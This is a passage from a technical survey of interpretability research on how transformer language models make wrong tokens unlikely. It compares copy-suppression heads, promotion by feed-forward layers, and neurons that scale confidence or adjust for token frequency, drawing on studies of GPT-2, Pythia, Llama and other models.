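Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false statement with the true one, so that copying would give the right answer. The share of right answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by five and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. It also fell below 70% in Pythia-6.9B, a model about 60 times larger, whose wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The heads lower the logit of a copied token whether or not it is correct, because strengthening them should have done no harm if they suppressed falsehoods.

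In the original experiment, the true answer won mostly when the subject of the sentence contained it, as "Microsoft Word" contains "Microsoft". This was the case in 62% of GPT-2's prompts. At the tenfold setting, the model gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the true nor the false answer. When one candidate's logit is lowered, which token takes its place depends on what the rest of the network promotes.

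In the example with "Mary" and "John", L10H7 lowers "Mary", the right answer, because it is also an earlier word that copying heads promote. The reduction is too small to change the model's first choice. On average over all text, the head still lowers the loss, perhaps because it restrains overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 spreads the probability over more tokens and that GPT-2 Small goes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident without the head's direct contribution. L10H7 fits the strongest form of the attenuation account poorly, because it makes the wrong tokens more probable when the copied token is the right one.

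### Questions with several right answers

When a language model lists several answers to a question, it has to avoid repeating the ones it has already given. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct do this by promoting all the answers at every step and then suppressing the ones already given. For example, when asked for three Chinese cities, the models still promote "Beijing" after writing it and then suppress it, instead of recalling only new cities.

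Yan and Jia asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analysed the runs in which all three answers were correct. They converted the output of each attention layer and each feed-forward layer into logits. In the middle layers, attention mainly copied the subject of the question, such as "China", to the last position. The feed-forward layers then raised the logits of all three answers, including any the model had already written. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the logits of the answers already written, and the feed-forward layers contributed less to them.

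Feed-forward layers can't directly access the earlier word "Beijing", so attention has to supply the information. When the model is about to write its second answer, attention heads attend to "Beijing" and add a vector to the last position that lowers the logit of "Beijing". The feed-forward layers that follow receive the altered residual stream and lower that logit further.

Yan and Jia tested this sequence in two ways. To measure attention's contribution, they used a method they call Token Lens, which converts into logits only what the heads collected from an earlier answer's tokens. The earlier answer's logit was negative in the last layers. To test the feed-forward layers, they set the attention from the last position to the earlier answer to zero and ran the model again. The feed-forward layers now gave that answer a higher logit and new answers lower ones, so information from the earlier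 answer had been lowering its own logit and raising theirs. For example, when attention carries information from "Beijing" to the last position, the feed-forward layers lower the logit of "Beijing" and raise that of "Shanghai".

The second test cut the connection in every layer, which removed all information about the earlier answer from the last position. It therefore can't distinguish a feed-forward layer that amplifies the subtraction from one that responds to some separate sign that the model has already used "Beijing". Yan and Jia also used only one wording of the question for each model and topic, and only 10% to 15% of the runs on songs and films were correct. Still, these results favour attenuation over promotion more clearly than most. The late layers lower the logits of the old answers while raising those of the new ones, so the old answers lose more probability than they would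 if the layers only raised the new ones.

### Forbidden answers

An instruction can also make a correct answer wrong. In the Llama 2 experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model had to complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" without using a forbidden word. Forbidding the correct answer (here "California") instead of an irrelevant word such as "Florida" reduced the correct answer's odds more than a thousandfold on average across the dataset.

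Wang and colleagues counted 1,057 components in the 7-billion-parameter model: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers. They took each component's output from a run in which the right answer was forbidden and put it into a run in which an irrelevant word was forbidden. They held all the other components' outputs fixed, so they measured only direct effects. Then they ranked the components by how much each suppressed the answer and transferred their outputs cumulatively, starting with the most suppressive. Transferring the first 35 (28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers) matched the effect of transferring all 1,057. It took 36 components in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter one.

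Some of the other thousand components also affect the suppression. Those at the bottom of the ranking reduce it, and the effect dropped sharply once the researchers included them. The first 35 therefore had to match only the suppression that remains after this reduction.

The leading heads partly resemble L10H7. The top ten put an average of 19.64% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads. They also attend to it more when it is the right answer, which suggests that the model's own prediction helps direct their attention. Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate how much each head raises or lowers the logit of a token it reads, relative to other tokens. On this score, where a negative number means that a head lowers what it reads, the top ten heads averaged −1.22 and the others +0.12.

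But the group follows no single rule. The most important head, L18H9, puts 57.1% of its attention on the forbidden word. The twelfth most important head puts 0.04% there, so it can hardly be suppressing the word by reading it directly. A head outside the group of 35 attends to the word more than the twelfth does and suppresses what it reads more strongly. Wang and colleagues could not fully work out what directs the attention of even one of these heads.

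Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, compared cases in which a similar instruction worked with cases in which it failed. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. Among questions where that word would otherwise have had a probability of at least 80%, the instruction cut its average probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when it worked and from 0.94 to 0.86 when it failed. The last layer's contributions to the forbidden word's logit were as follows:

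| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Model used the word | −0.8 | +12.4 |

Attention lowered the logit in both groups, as the attenuation account would predict. But the difference between success and failure was about 0.4 points for attention and 2.8 for the feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer raised the forbidden word's logit in both groups, but less when the instruction worked, so most of the difference in this layer came from weaker promotion. Attention in earlier layers may have caused the weakening, as in Yan and Jia's models, but no single layer's attention output was decisive. When Rana replaced any one of these outputs with the one from a run without the instruction, the word's average probability never changed by more than 0.10. Replacing the whole residual stream after the second-to-last layer raised that probability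 by 0.24 in the successful cases.

In 27% of failures, the instruction not to use a word made that word more likely than it had been without any instruction. Naming the word puts it into the context, where suppressing heads can attend to it but copying heads can also copy it.

### Copying comes first in training

If some heads exist to correct copying by others, there may be a stage in training when the copying has begun but the correction has not. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found such a stage in the Pythia models, whose developers released copies from many points in training. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John and compared the logits of the two names, a test on which random guessing would be right half the time.

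The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy began near 50%, fell to 31.7% after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and later became high. At the low point, the model gave "John", the repeated name, an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%. Its general ability to predict text improved throughout this period. The 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models had similar dips, as did all nine additional runs of the smallest model with different random seeds, data orders or initial parameters.

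Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that raised the logit of the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences in which no name was repeated. At the low point, this moved the difference between the two logits towards "Mary" by 0.80 points in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.38 in the largest of the three. To check that these heads copy, they changed only the heads' input at the first "John" to what it would have been with another name there. The heads' contribution shifted towards that other name.

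The head that would later suppress the repeated name was almost inactive at this stage. In the smallest model, it put 0.9% of its attention on the second "John" and lowered that name's logit by 0.03 points. These figures rose to 85% and 1.3 points a thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, and to 93% and 6.2 points by the end of training. Replacing this head's output with an average in the finished model cut the lead of "Mary" by 2.66 points, but the model still chose correctly 78% of the time, so other components must contribute.

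They also copied the finished head's parameters into the same head of the early model and left the rest unchanged. The early model had favoured "John" by 0.75 points. After the change it favoured "Mary" by 0.85, which closed 35% of the gap to the finished model. The same procedure closed 68% and 41% of the gap in the two larger models. This is strong evidence that a missing suppressor contributed to the dip, because the early model improved without any change to its copying heads.

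Other interventions had opposite effects early and late in training. The table shows the change in the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, so a positive number is an improvement.

| Model | What the researchers replaced | Early | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | State at the second "John" | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Pythia 6.9B | State at the second "John" | +0.84 | −4.12 |
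| Pythia 12B | State at the second "John" | +0.43 | −3.96 |
| OLMo-1B | State at the second "John" | +0.04 | −5.14 |
| GPT-2, run A | Output of the first feed-forward layer | +1.12 | −4.08 |
| GPT-2, run B | Output of the first feed-forward layer | +1.47 | −4.61 |
| GPT-2, run A | Output of the later suppressing head | about 0 | −1.93 |
| GPT-2, run B | Output of the later suppressing head | about 0 | −1.51 |

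Removing information about the repetition helps the model early in training, when that information makes its predictions worse, but does great damage to the finished model, which uses the information to suppress "John". In the smallest Pythia model, replacing the state at the second "John" with random numbers had almost the same effect as replacing it with a state from another sentence, which suggests that the effect came from losing the information rather than from what replaced it. For the GPT-2 and OLMo models, the evidence supports only a similar order of events, and Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that these models contain the same copying and suppressing heads as the three small Pythia models.

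This order is evidence about why negative heads form. McDougall and colleagues had suggested that the heads might correct naive copying, reduce overconfidence, or compensate for a side effect of GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding vectors. The shared vectors cannot explain the heads in Pythia, which uses separate ones. The delay fits the idea that the heads correct copying, and the gradient argument gives a reason for the delay, since training strongly lowers a wrong token's logit only once the model has started to give that token a high probability. But Dahiya and Blondin do not settle on a cause, and their heads may not follow L10H7's rule, because the Pythia heads lower the repeated, wrong name in this task, whereas L10H7 lowers the right one.

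### Which tokens these heads can reach

Some heads avoid repeated tokens without lowering any logit directly. L1H5 in GPT-2 Small, nicknamed the "self-hating" head, attends from a word to others of the same kind, from "cat" to "dog" or from "red" to "blue", but not to the word itself or to other copies of it. If no related word is available, it attends to the start of the text. Its attention score for two identical tokens with the vector $x$ is approximately

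$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,(p_k \cdot x)^2$$

where the directions $p_k$ and the numbers $\lambda_k$ come from the head's weights. The squares are never negative, so every negative $\lambda_k$ reduces the score of an exact copy, and 33 of the 64 are negative. Making them more negative in a calculation from the weights strengthens the effect, and moving them towards zero weakens it. The head shrinks what it would otherwise collect from a copy, which resembles attenuation in the second sense. But it acts in the second layer, on words the model has read and not on words it might predict, so it is no evidence that the model suppresses unlikely tokens.

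The detailed evidence for heads that lower logits comes mostly from small models. GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters, and Dahiya and Blondin established their full account only in models of up to 1 billion. McDougall and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 Medium with attention patterns like L10H7's, and weaker instances in Pythia. They found no head in a larger model that was as clean an example as L10H7, though they repeatedly found heads in Llama models whose weights tend to reverse what they read. Suppression in larger models may be more specialised. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favours the copied falsehood when the answer is a place and the true answer when the answer is a language. A single head's effect can also be modest. In Gemma 3 12B, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reversed one head's response to a negated question, which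 made the original answer about 14% more probable.

These heads also act on few tokens. GPT-2 Small reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so even a text with no repeated tokens would contain only 2% of its vocabulary. L10H7 can lower a token by this mechanism only if the token, or a close variant, occurs in the text, and most of its effect comes from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model already predicts most strongly. Yan and Jia's models suppress one or two earlier answers and the subject of the question, and Wang and colleagues' models suppress one forbidden word. In all these cases, the heads act on tokens that would otherwise be serious candidates. Copy suppression cannot explain why "parliament" is very unlikely after "All's fair in love and", because the word does not occur in the sentence and the earlier layers do not predict it.

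## The promotion account: wrong tokens lose because others gain

According to the promotion account, the network raises the logits of tokens that fit the context and never acts on most wrong tokens. The tokens it doesn't raise lose probability because softmax makes all the probabilities sum to one.

The arithmetic of the three-token example also applies to a full vocabulary. Suppose that a component adds $c$ to the logits of a set of tokens whose combined probability is $P$. Every token outside the set then goes from $p_i$ to

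$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1 - P + P e^{c}}$$

If all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary start with the same logit and the network raises "Paris" by 12.2 points, "Paris" gets a probability of 80% and every other token gets about four in a million. To reach the same distribution by suppression, the network would have to lower 50,256 logits by 12.2 points each. Promotion also requires less information, because the network has to detect "France" to raise "Paris" but doesn't have to determine that "sushi" would be out of place.

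### Promotion and elimination in feed-forward layers

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) introduced this view in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They split each feed-forward layer's output into sub-updates, one per neuron, and scored each sub-update by its direct effect on a token's logit.

Many sub-updates have a recognisable theme. Graduate students took 120 randomly chosen output vectors in GPT-2 Small and examined the 30 tokens that each one raises most. They matched 37% of these tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One output vector, for example, raises "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

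To find out how tokens win and lose, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 medium and WikiLM, a 16-layer model with a vocabulary of 267,744 words. They converted the residual stream into a prediction before and after each feed-forward layer and looked for two kinds of event. In a saturation event, the layer moves the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stays. In an elimination event, the layer moves the leading token out of first place, as when "cow" drops from first to fifth behind "dog" and "cat". They then recorded the scores that the layer's ten largest sub-updates gave to the token that had risen or fallen.

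| Model | Token | Highest score | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Rose to first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | Fell from first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Rose to first place | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Fell from first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

The tokens that fell had average scores close to zero. Those averages should have been clearly negative if the layers eliminated candidates by lowering their logits. The tokens that rose had much higher top scores than those that fell, so Geva and colleagues conclude that a token wins when a few neurons push it up strongly, and that the losing tokens are not eliminated directly.

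An average near zero can still hide large opposing effects. In GPT-2, a single neuron lowered the falling token's logit by as much as 3.6 points, and the largest reductions for the winning tokens were even greater. The layers therefore do suppress tokens, but the largest sub-updates do not suppress the losing tokens in particular. The ten largest sub-updates also typically account for only about 5% of the summed lengths of all the sub-updates in a layer. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons per layer, so if each of the other 4,086 lowered the falling token's logit by just 0.001 points, together they would lower it by about 4.

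The pattern also fails at the end of the network. In the last two layers of GPT-2 medium and the last three of WikiLM, some of the largest sub-updates strongly lower the leading token's score. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to less than 2% of the neurons. These neurons mostly raise either rare tokens or very common ones, and they are most active when the next token is easy to predict. Gurnee and colleagues later found a sudden shift to suppression neurons at the end of models of the same size. The promotion account of feed-forward layers therefore fits best before the final layers.

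Geva and colleagues also tested whether promotion alone could keep a model from producing unwanted text. They held ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" at a high activation. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations from GPT-2 fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. A filter that set the logits of banned words to minus infinity, the most extreme attenuation possible in the first sense, reduced it only to 46.9%. The comparison somewhat favors promotion, because the filter can only block words on its list, while the ten neurons change the tone of the whole text. The intervention also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3. The experiment shows what promotion can do when researchers impose it, and the network may behave differently unaided.

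### Two ways to compute "not an amphibian"

Negation allows a more direct test. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The suppression hypothesis is that the model promotes animals in general, including frogs, and then lowers the logits of the amphibians. The construction hypothesis is that the model combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that promotes "mammal" or "dog", so "frog" loses without any component lowering its logit. Suppression here is attenuation in the first sense, and construction is a form of promotion.

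The model has to combine "not" and "amphibian" somewhere to produce the right answer. "Not" can precede almost anything, so it favours no particular animal, and "amphibian" on its own favours "frog".

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a negated prompt and a positive one that replaces "not" with "indeed", and the two prompts have different right answers, such as "dog" and "frog". They tested six models of roughly 7 billion parameters and traced the computation in two of them, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

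In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier applied to the state at that position could detect negation almost perfectly. In Llama, attention around layer 14 of 32 then carries the result to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers blocked attention there.

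To see what this attention contributes, they applied the logit lens to the attention outputs in layers 10 to 18. Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then labelled the ten tokens that each output raised most. In more than 80% of the examples, at least one layer promoted a token related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not a gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". They used the same method on the tokens with the lowest logits and found tokens related to the excluded concept in more than 30% of the examples. For example, when the concept was Europe, the outputs lowered "european" and "Europeans". Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14.

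Later feed-forward layers, roughly 17 to 25, turn the intermediate concept into specific answers. Zhou and colleagues examined them with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. After "operating systems that are not open source", one direction promoted "Windows" and ".exe". They checked about 20 examples by hand and found readable directions of this kind in 8. The tokens these directions lowered were mostly unintelligible. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both construction and suppression, with construction contributing more.

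### Why the models still answer "frog"

Although the models compute the negation, they often get the answer wrong. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, positive prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Negated, late attention removed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 95.2 |
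| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 97.5 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 95.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 97.8 |

A model answers a negated prompt accurately if "dog" gets a higher logit than "frog". It is sensitive to the negation if the logit of "dog" relative to "frog" is higher after "not" than after "indeed". If "dog" trails by 5 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not", the model has responded to the negation but still prefers "frog". A model with accuracy near 50% could therefore appear to be guessing when it is responding to the negation almost every time, but too weakly.

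Zhou and colleagues blame attention heads in the middle and late layers, which they call shortcut heads. These heads promote "frog" because it goes with "amphibian", even when "amphibian" follows "not". To remove their influence, the researchers chose a layer and, from there on, let the last position attend only to itself and the first token. The last position already puts 64% to 80% of its attention on these two tokens, so the change is milder than it sounds. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points across all six models, though about a third of the answers were still wrong. The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts.

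The failures thus come partly from promoting the wrong token. In OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered, much like the accuracy of the Pythia models that copied the repeated name before they learned to suppress it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) describes a related conflict in models told not to mention a word, where early layers suppress the word while a few heads in the middle layers amplify it.

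### What the two percentages measure

A defender of attenuation can accept these results and still dispute the conclusion that construction matters more. Zhou and colleagues found both mechanisms, and the 80% and 30% figures do not measure how much each contributes. Each figure is the share of examples in which at least one suitable token appeared among 90 candidates (ten from each of nine layers), however small the effect. An output that raises "solid" by a tenth of a point therefore counts as much as one that lowers "gas" by three points.

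The two searches were also unequal. Far more tokens fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", and the labelling model's instructions included a lenient example that counted "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Without a count of such matches in the positive prompts, it is hard to tell how many of the 80% would have occurred anyway.

Promoted tokens are also easier to recognise than suppressed ones. If a component raises "solid" and "metal", a reader can guess what it does. If it lowers thousands of tokens slightly, the bottom of its list may look like noise even though the combined effect is large. The unintelligible tokens that Zhou and colleagues found could therefore mean either that suppression is weak or that their method cannot detect it. But some suppression is easy to recognise, since GPT-2 has suppression neurons for open parentheses and for years. Explaining the result as undetected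 suppression therefore requires assuming that suppression is more diffuse in the models Zhou and colleagues studied.

Blocking attention at layer 14 doesn't distinguish promotion from suppression either, because it removes everything the layer raises and everything it lowers at the same time. There is causal evidence that this attention matters, but the division into construction and suppression depends on interpreting lists of tokens.

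### Weaker retrieval and favourite answers

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* comes closer to separating the two, because its experiments change suppressing and promoting components one group at a time. The researchers asked eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When the models had correctly answered the same question without "not", they repeated that answer 37% to 71% of the time.

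In Gemma 3 12B, certain heads retrieve "Madrid" by attending to "Spain", and they attend to it less under negation. One such head's attention fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer. Other heads promote city names in general, and a set of neurons promotes a default alternative such as "Paris".

The weaker retrieval is attenuation in the second sense, because the vector that carries "Madrid" shrinks. But a supporter of the promotion account could also cite this result as evidence, because these heads promote "Madrid" less strongly rather than writing against it.

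The researchers then tried to repair the failures, in which the model had always repeated its answer. Removing what the selected heads collected from words like "Spain" changed 5% of the answers. Doubling the neurons' response to negation changed 41%, and doing both changed 42%. The paper attributes the failures to suppression that is too weak, but judging from these results, promoting an alternative more strongly seems to be the more effective remedy. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers selected neurons that widen the gap between the alternative and the original answer, and such neurons could be lowering "Madrid" as well as raising "Paris".

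The neurons tend to promote the same alternatives whatever the original answer was. This is a problem when the alternative they usually promote is the answer to avoid, as "Paris" would be in a question about France. Gemma changed its answer in 34% of such cases and 53% of the others. A component that identified the wrong answer and lowered its logit would not have this problem.

### Facts against copied falsehoods

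In *Competition of Mechanisms*, GPT-2 Small ranked the copied falsehood ("Google" as the developer of the iPhone) above the fact ("Apple") in 96% of the prompts. The logit lens showed the logits of both answers growing steadily through the network, from below 1 to about 15. The losing token's logit rises too, as expected under the promotion account, and "Google" wins because its logit rises further.

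The forbidden words in Rana's experiment may have lost in the same way. When the instruction worked, the word's probability under the logit lens peaked around layer 25 and then fell by the end of the network at layer 27. But layer 27's components together added about 8.5 points to the word's logit, so other tokens probably gained more. This is uncertain, because the final normalisation can shrink earlier layers' contributions when the last layer makes the residual stream vector longer.

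When "Apple" does win, however, suppression is a large part of the reason. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, account for almost 70% of the attention heads' support for the true answer over the false one. Both work by copy suppression, lowering "Google" without raising "Apple". Ablating both cut the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.7%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. Even without the false sentence, GPT-2 Small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 statements, so they built a cleaner set of prompts. The main results held. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

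Rewording the prompt worked about as well. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 Small gave the true answer in 50% of cases with no change to its heads. The question prompts were a different and smaller set, but Campregher and colleagues saw a similar effect on the original 10,000 statements, where rewording only the first sentence raised the number of true answers from 412 to 2,186. This is probably because the model copies less readily when the second sentence doesn't repeat the first. If so, weaker promotion of "Google" can help "Apple" about as much as stronger suppression does.

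Both kinds of head had less influence in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favours the copied answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. They tried switching off the copying head and, separately, strengthening the two heads that most favour the true answer, but the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22% at most. The larger model may divide the work among more components, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

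### Tokens that nothing promotes

These experiments all concern serious candidates. Geva and colleagues followed the leading token, Zhou and colleagues read a handful of tokens at each end of the list, and *Competition of Mechanisms* compared two answers. The case for promotion in the rest of the vocabulary therefore depends mainly on arithmetic, but it is strong. Raising one token's score by 12 points is enough to make 50,000 others very unlikely, whereas the suppression neurons and heads found so far act on only a few tokens at a time.

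But promotion cannot explain why some of those unlikely tokens are far less likely than others. If the network raised only "Paris", the probability of every other token would be divided by the same number, so "table" and a rare fragment of computer code would keep the same ratio. Some differences could arise because unembedding vectors overlap, so that a component that raises "Paris" also raises "London" a little and "table" hardly at all. The rest must come from the logits that the tokens have before any promotion, which the promotion account does not explain.

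## Adjustments that affect the whole vocabulary at once

On the whole-vocabulary account, settings shared by all tokens determine how improbable the unlikely tokens are overall and how their probabilities differ, including the differences that promotion doesn't explain. The best-studied settings are the model's overall confidence and each token's frequency in ordinary text. For example, "sushi" gets a low probability after "The capital of France is" because the word is uncommon in general and the model is confident of its answer, so no component has to recognise "sushi" as a wrong continuation.

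### Multiplying every logit by the same factor

A model becomes more or less confident when all its logits grow or shrink by the same factor $\beta$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta z_j)}$$

Adding a constant to every logit has no effect, but multiplying them stretches or compresses the gaps between them. People who generate text with a model often do this deliberately through a setting called temperature, which divides every logit by a chosen number. A temperature of 2 halves the logits, and a temperature of 0.5 doubles them. In the three-token example, the results are:

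| Factor | Logits | Right | Wrong | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0022 |

The order of the tokens never changes, but smaller logits bring the probabilities closer together, so a network that weakened all its signals equally would make unlikely tokens more probable. The rate of change at $\beta = 1$ gives the general rule:

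$$\frac{d \log p_i}{d\beta} = z_i - \sum_j p_j z_j$$

A larger factor makes a token less probable if its logit is below the probability-weighted average logit, which is 2.6 in the example. In a real vocabulary, nearly every token's logit is below the average.

The factor matters even more in a large vocabulary. Suppose 200,000 tokens have logits 13.8 points below the top token's, which gives the top token a probability of about 83%. Halving every logit reduces the gap to 6.9 points. Each of the other tokens is still a thousand times less likely than the top token, but there are 200,000 of them, so the top token's probability drops to 0.5%.

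### Neurons that shrink all the logits

Some neurons seem to exist mainly to change this factor. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2's last layer with long output vectors that hardly favour any token over another, and named them entropy neurons. Training penalises large weights, so a long vector with no apparent effect on the logits probably has some other use. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identified that use.

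The unembedding barely reads some directions of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 entries, about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these. Their output makes the stream longer, and the final normalisation, which restores a standard length, then shrinks everything else in it. Let $u$ be the part of the final state that the unembedding reads and $v$ the part at right angles to it that the unembedding ignores. Leaving out the learned constants, the logit of token $i$ is

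$$z_i = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{w_i \cdot u}{\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2}}$$

A longer $v$ reduces every logit by the same factor. Suppose the state (3, 2) from the simplified example has a third entry that no unembedding vector reads. Raising that entry from 0 to 6.2 doubles the length of the state from 3.6 to 7.2. If normalisation then restores the original length, it halves the logits, from 3, 2 and 0 to 1.5, 1 and 0.

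To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, using 25,600 tokens of web text for GPT-2 Small. They then repeated the ablation with the scale of the final normalisation fixed at its original value. If the average size of the change is $T$ in the ordinary ablation and $D$ with the scale fixed, the share of the effect that depends on the scale is $1 - D/T$. $D$ and $T$ were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but $D$ was much smaller than $T$ for six entropy neurons. The share for entropy neurons was around 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where these neurons must also act in other ways.

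Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide an independent check in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm by dividing every state by the same fixed number. If entropy neurons act through the normalisation, they should have no effect in these models. Ablating the three strongest ones in GPT-2 Medium raised the loss in the original model but did not change it in the altered one. The altered model was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling these neurons is only part of the reason.

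Stolfo and colleagues tested entropy neurons on repeated text. They gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model can predict the next token from the original, and it becomes more accurate and more confident. One entropy neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, also becomes much more active. When the researchers capped its activation at its average over the original passage, the entropy fell by up to 70%. In natural text that repeated a run of six tokens, the entropy fell by up to 20%. The neuron appears to respond to a general sign that the text is repeating. Forcing one copying head to attend only to the first token cut the neuron's activation from about 9 to 4, but replacing that head's output with its average during repetition cut it only to about 8.

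Neuron 2378 makes correct predictions slightly worse but lowers the loss on confident mistakes. It also makes nearly every unlikely token more probable, which is the opposite of suppression. To explain low probabilities by adjustments to the whole vocabulary, we therefore have to point to contexts in which such neurons are less active and to whatever made the gaps between logits large in the first place.

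Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often changes a model's confidence considerably. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with nearly the same weights, before and after it, so something else must also control confidence. Entropy neurons also affect more than confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating them changed whether models answered from the prompt or from what they had learned in training, and did so more often than ablating random sets of neurons. Scaling alone could not do this, because it never changes which token ranks first.

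### Common tokens and rare tokens

A model that ignored context and predicted each token at its overall frequency would still give most tokens very low probabilities, because a few tokens are very common and the rest are rare. If a model starts from these frequencies, much of the low-probability tail is already present before it uses context.

GPT-2 stores some information about word frequency in a single vector. Its final LayerNorm ends by adding a learned vector $b$, which is the same at every position and so adds $w_i \cdot b$ to token $i$'s logit in every context. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2 Small this amount rises with the token's frequency (rank correlation 0.78). When they removed the vector, rare tokens became more probable and common ones less so. The Kullback–Leibler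 divergence between the model's average prediction and word frequencies in text like its training data rose from 0.14 to 0.83, and perplexity rose from 19.4 to 65.9.

Removing the vector from the largest GPT-2 raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17 and perplexity from 11.4 to 12.1. With the vector in place, this model matches word frequencies as well as the smaller one does, so it must store most of this information elsewhere. Many newer models have no such vector.

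Entropy neurons in GPT-2 should also move the predictions towards word frequencies, because they shrink the part of the logits that depends on context but leave $w_i \cdot b$ unchanged. This may be why Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small changed the predictions' distance from word frequencies more than ablating the neurons that adjust for frequency directly.

Stolfo and colleagues call the latter token frequency neurons. If $f_i$ is a token's frequency in the training data, such a neuron adds roughly $c \log f_i$ to its logit, where $c$ depends on the neuron's activation. The probabilities become

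$$p_i' = \frac{p_i f_i^{\,c}}{\sum_j p_j f_j^{\,c}}$$

With $c = 0.1$, a token a million times rarer than "the" becomes about four times less likely relative to it. A negative $c$ has the reverse effect.

To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron in the last layer of Pythia 410M and then undid the part of the change that followed the frequency pattern. For some neurons, this removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss. For the clearest cases in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the frequency pattern accounted for about 60% of the effect.

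One neuron in Pythia 410M makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This brings the model's predictions closer to actual word frequencies, evidently because the model would otherwise predict common tokens too often. The neuron makes the model less confident on ordinary text but more confident in repeated passages, perhaps because the token to be copied is often rarer than its competitors and so gains from the shift.

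### A constant boost for frequent tokens

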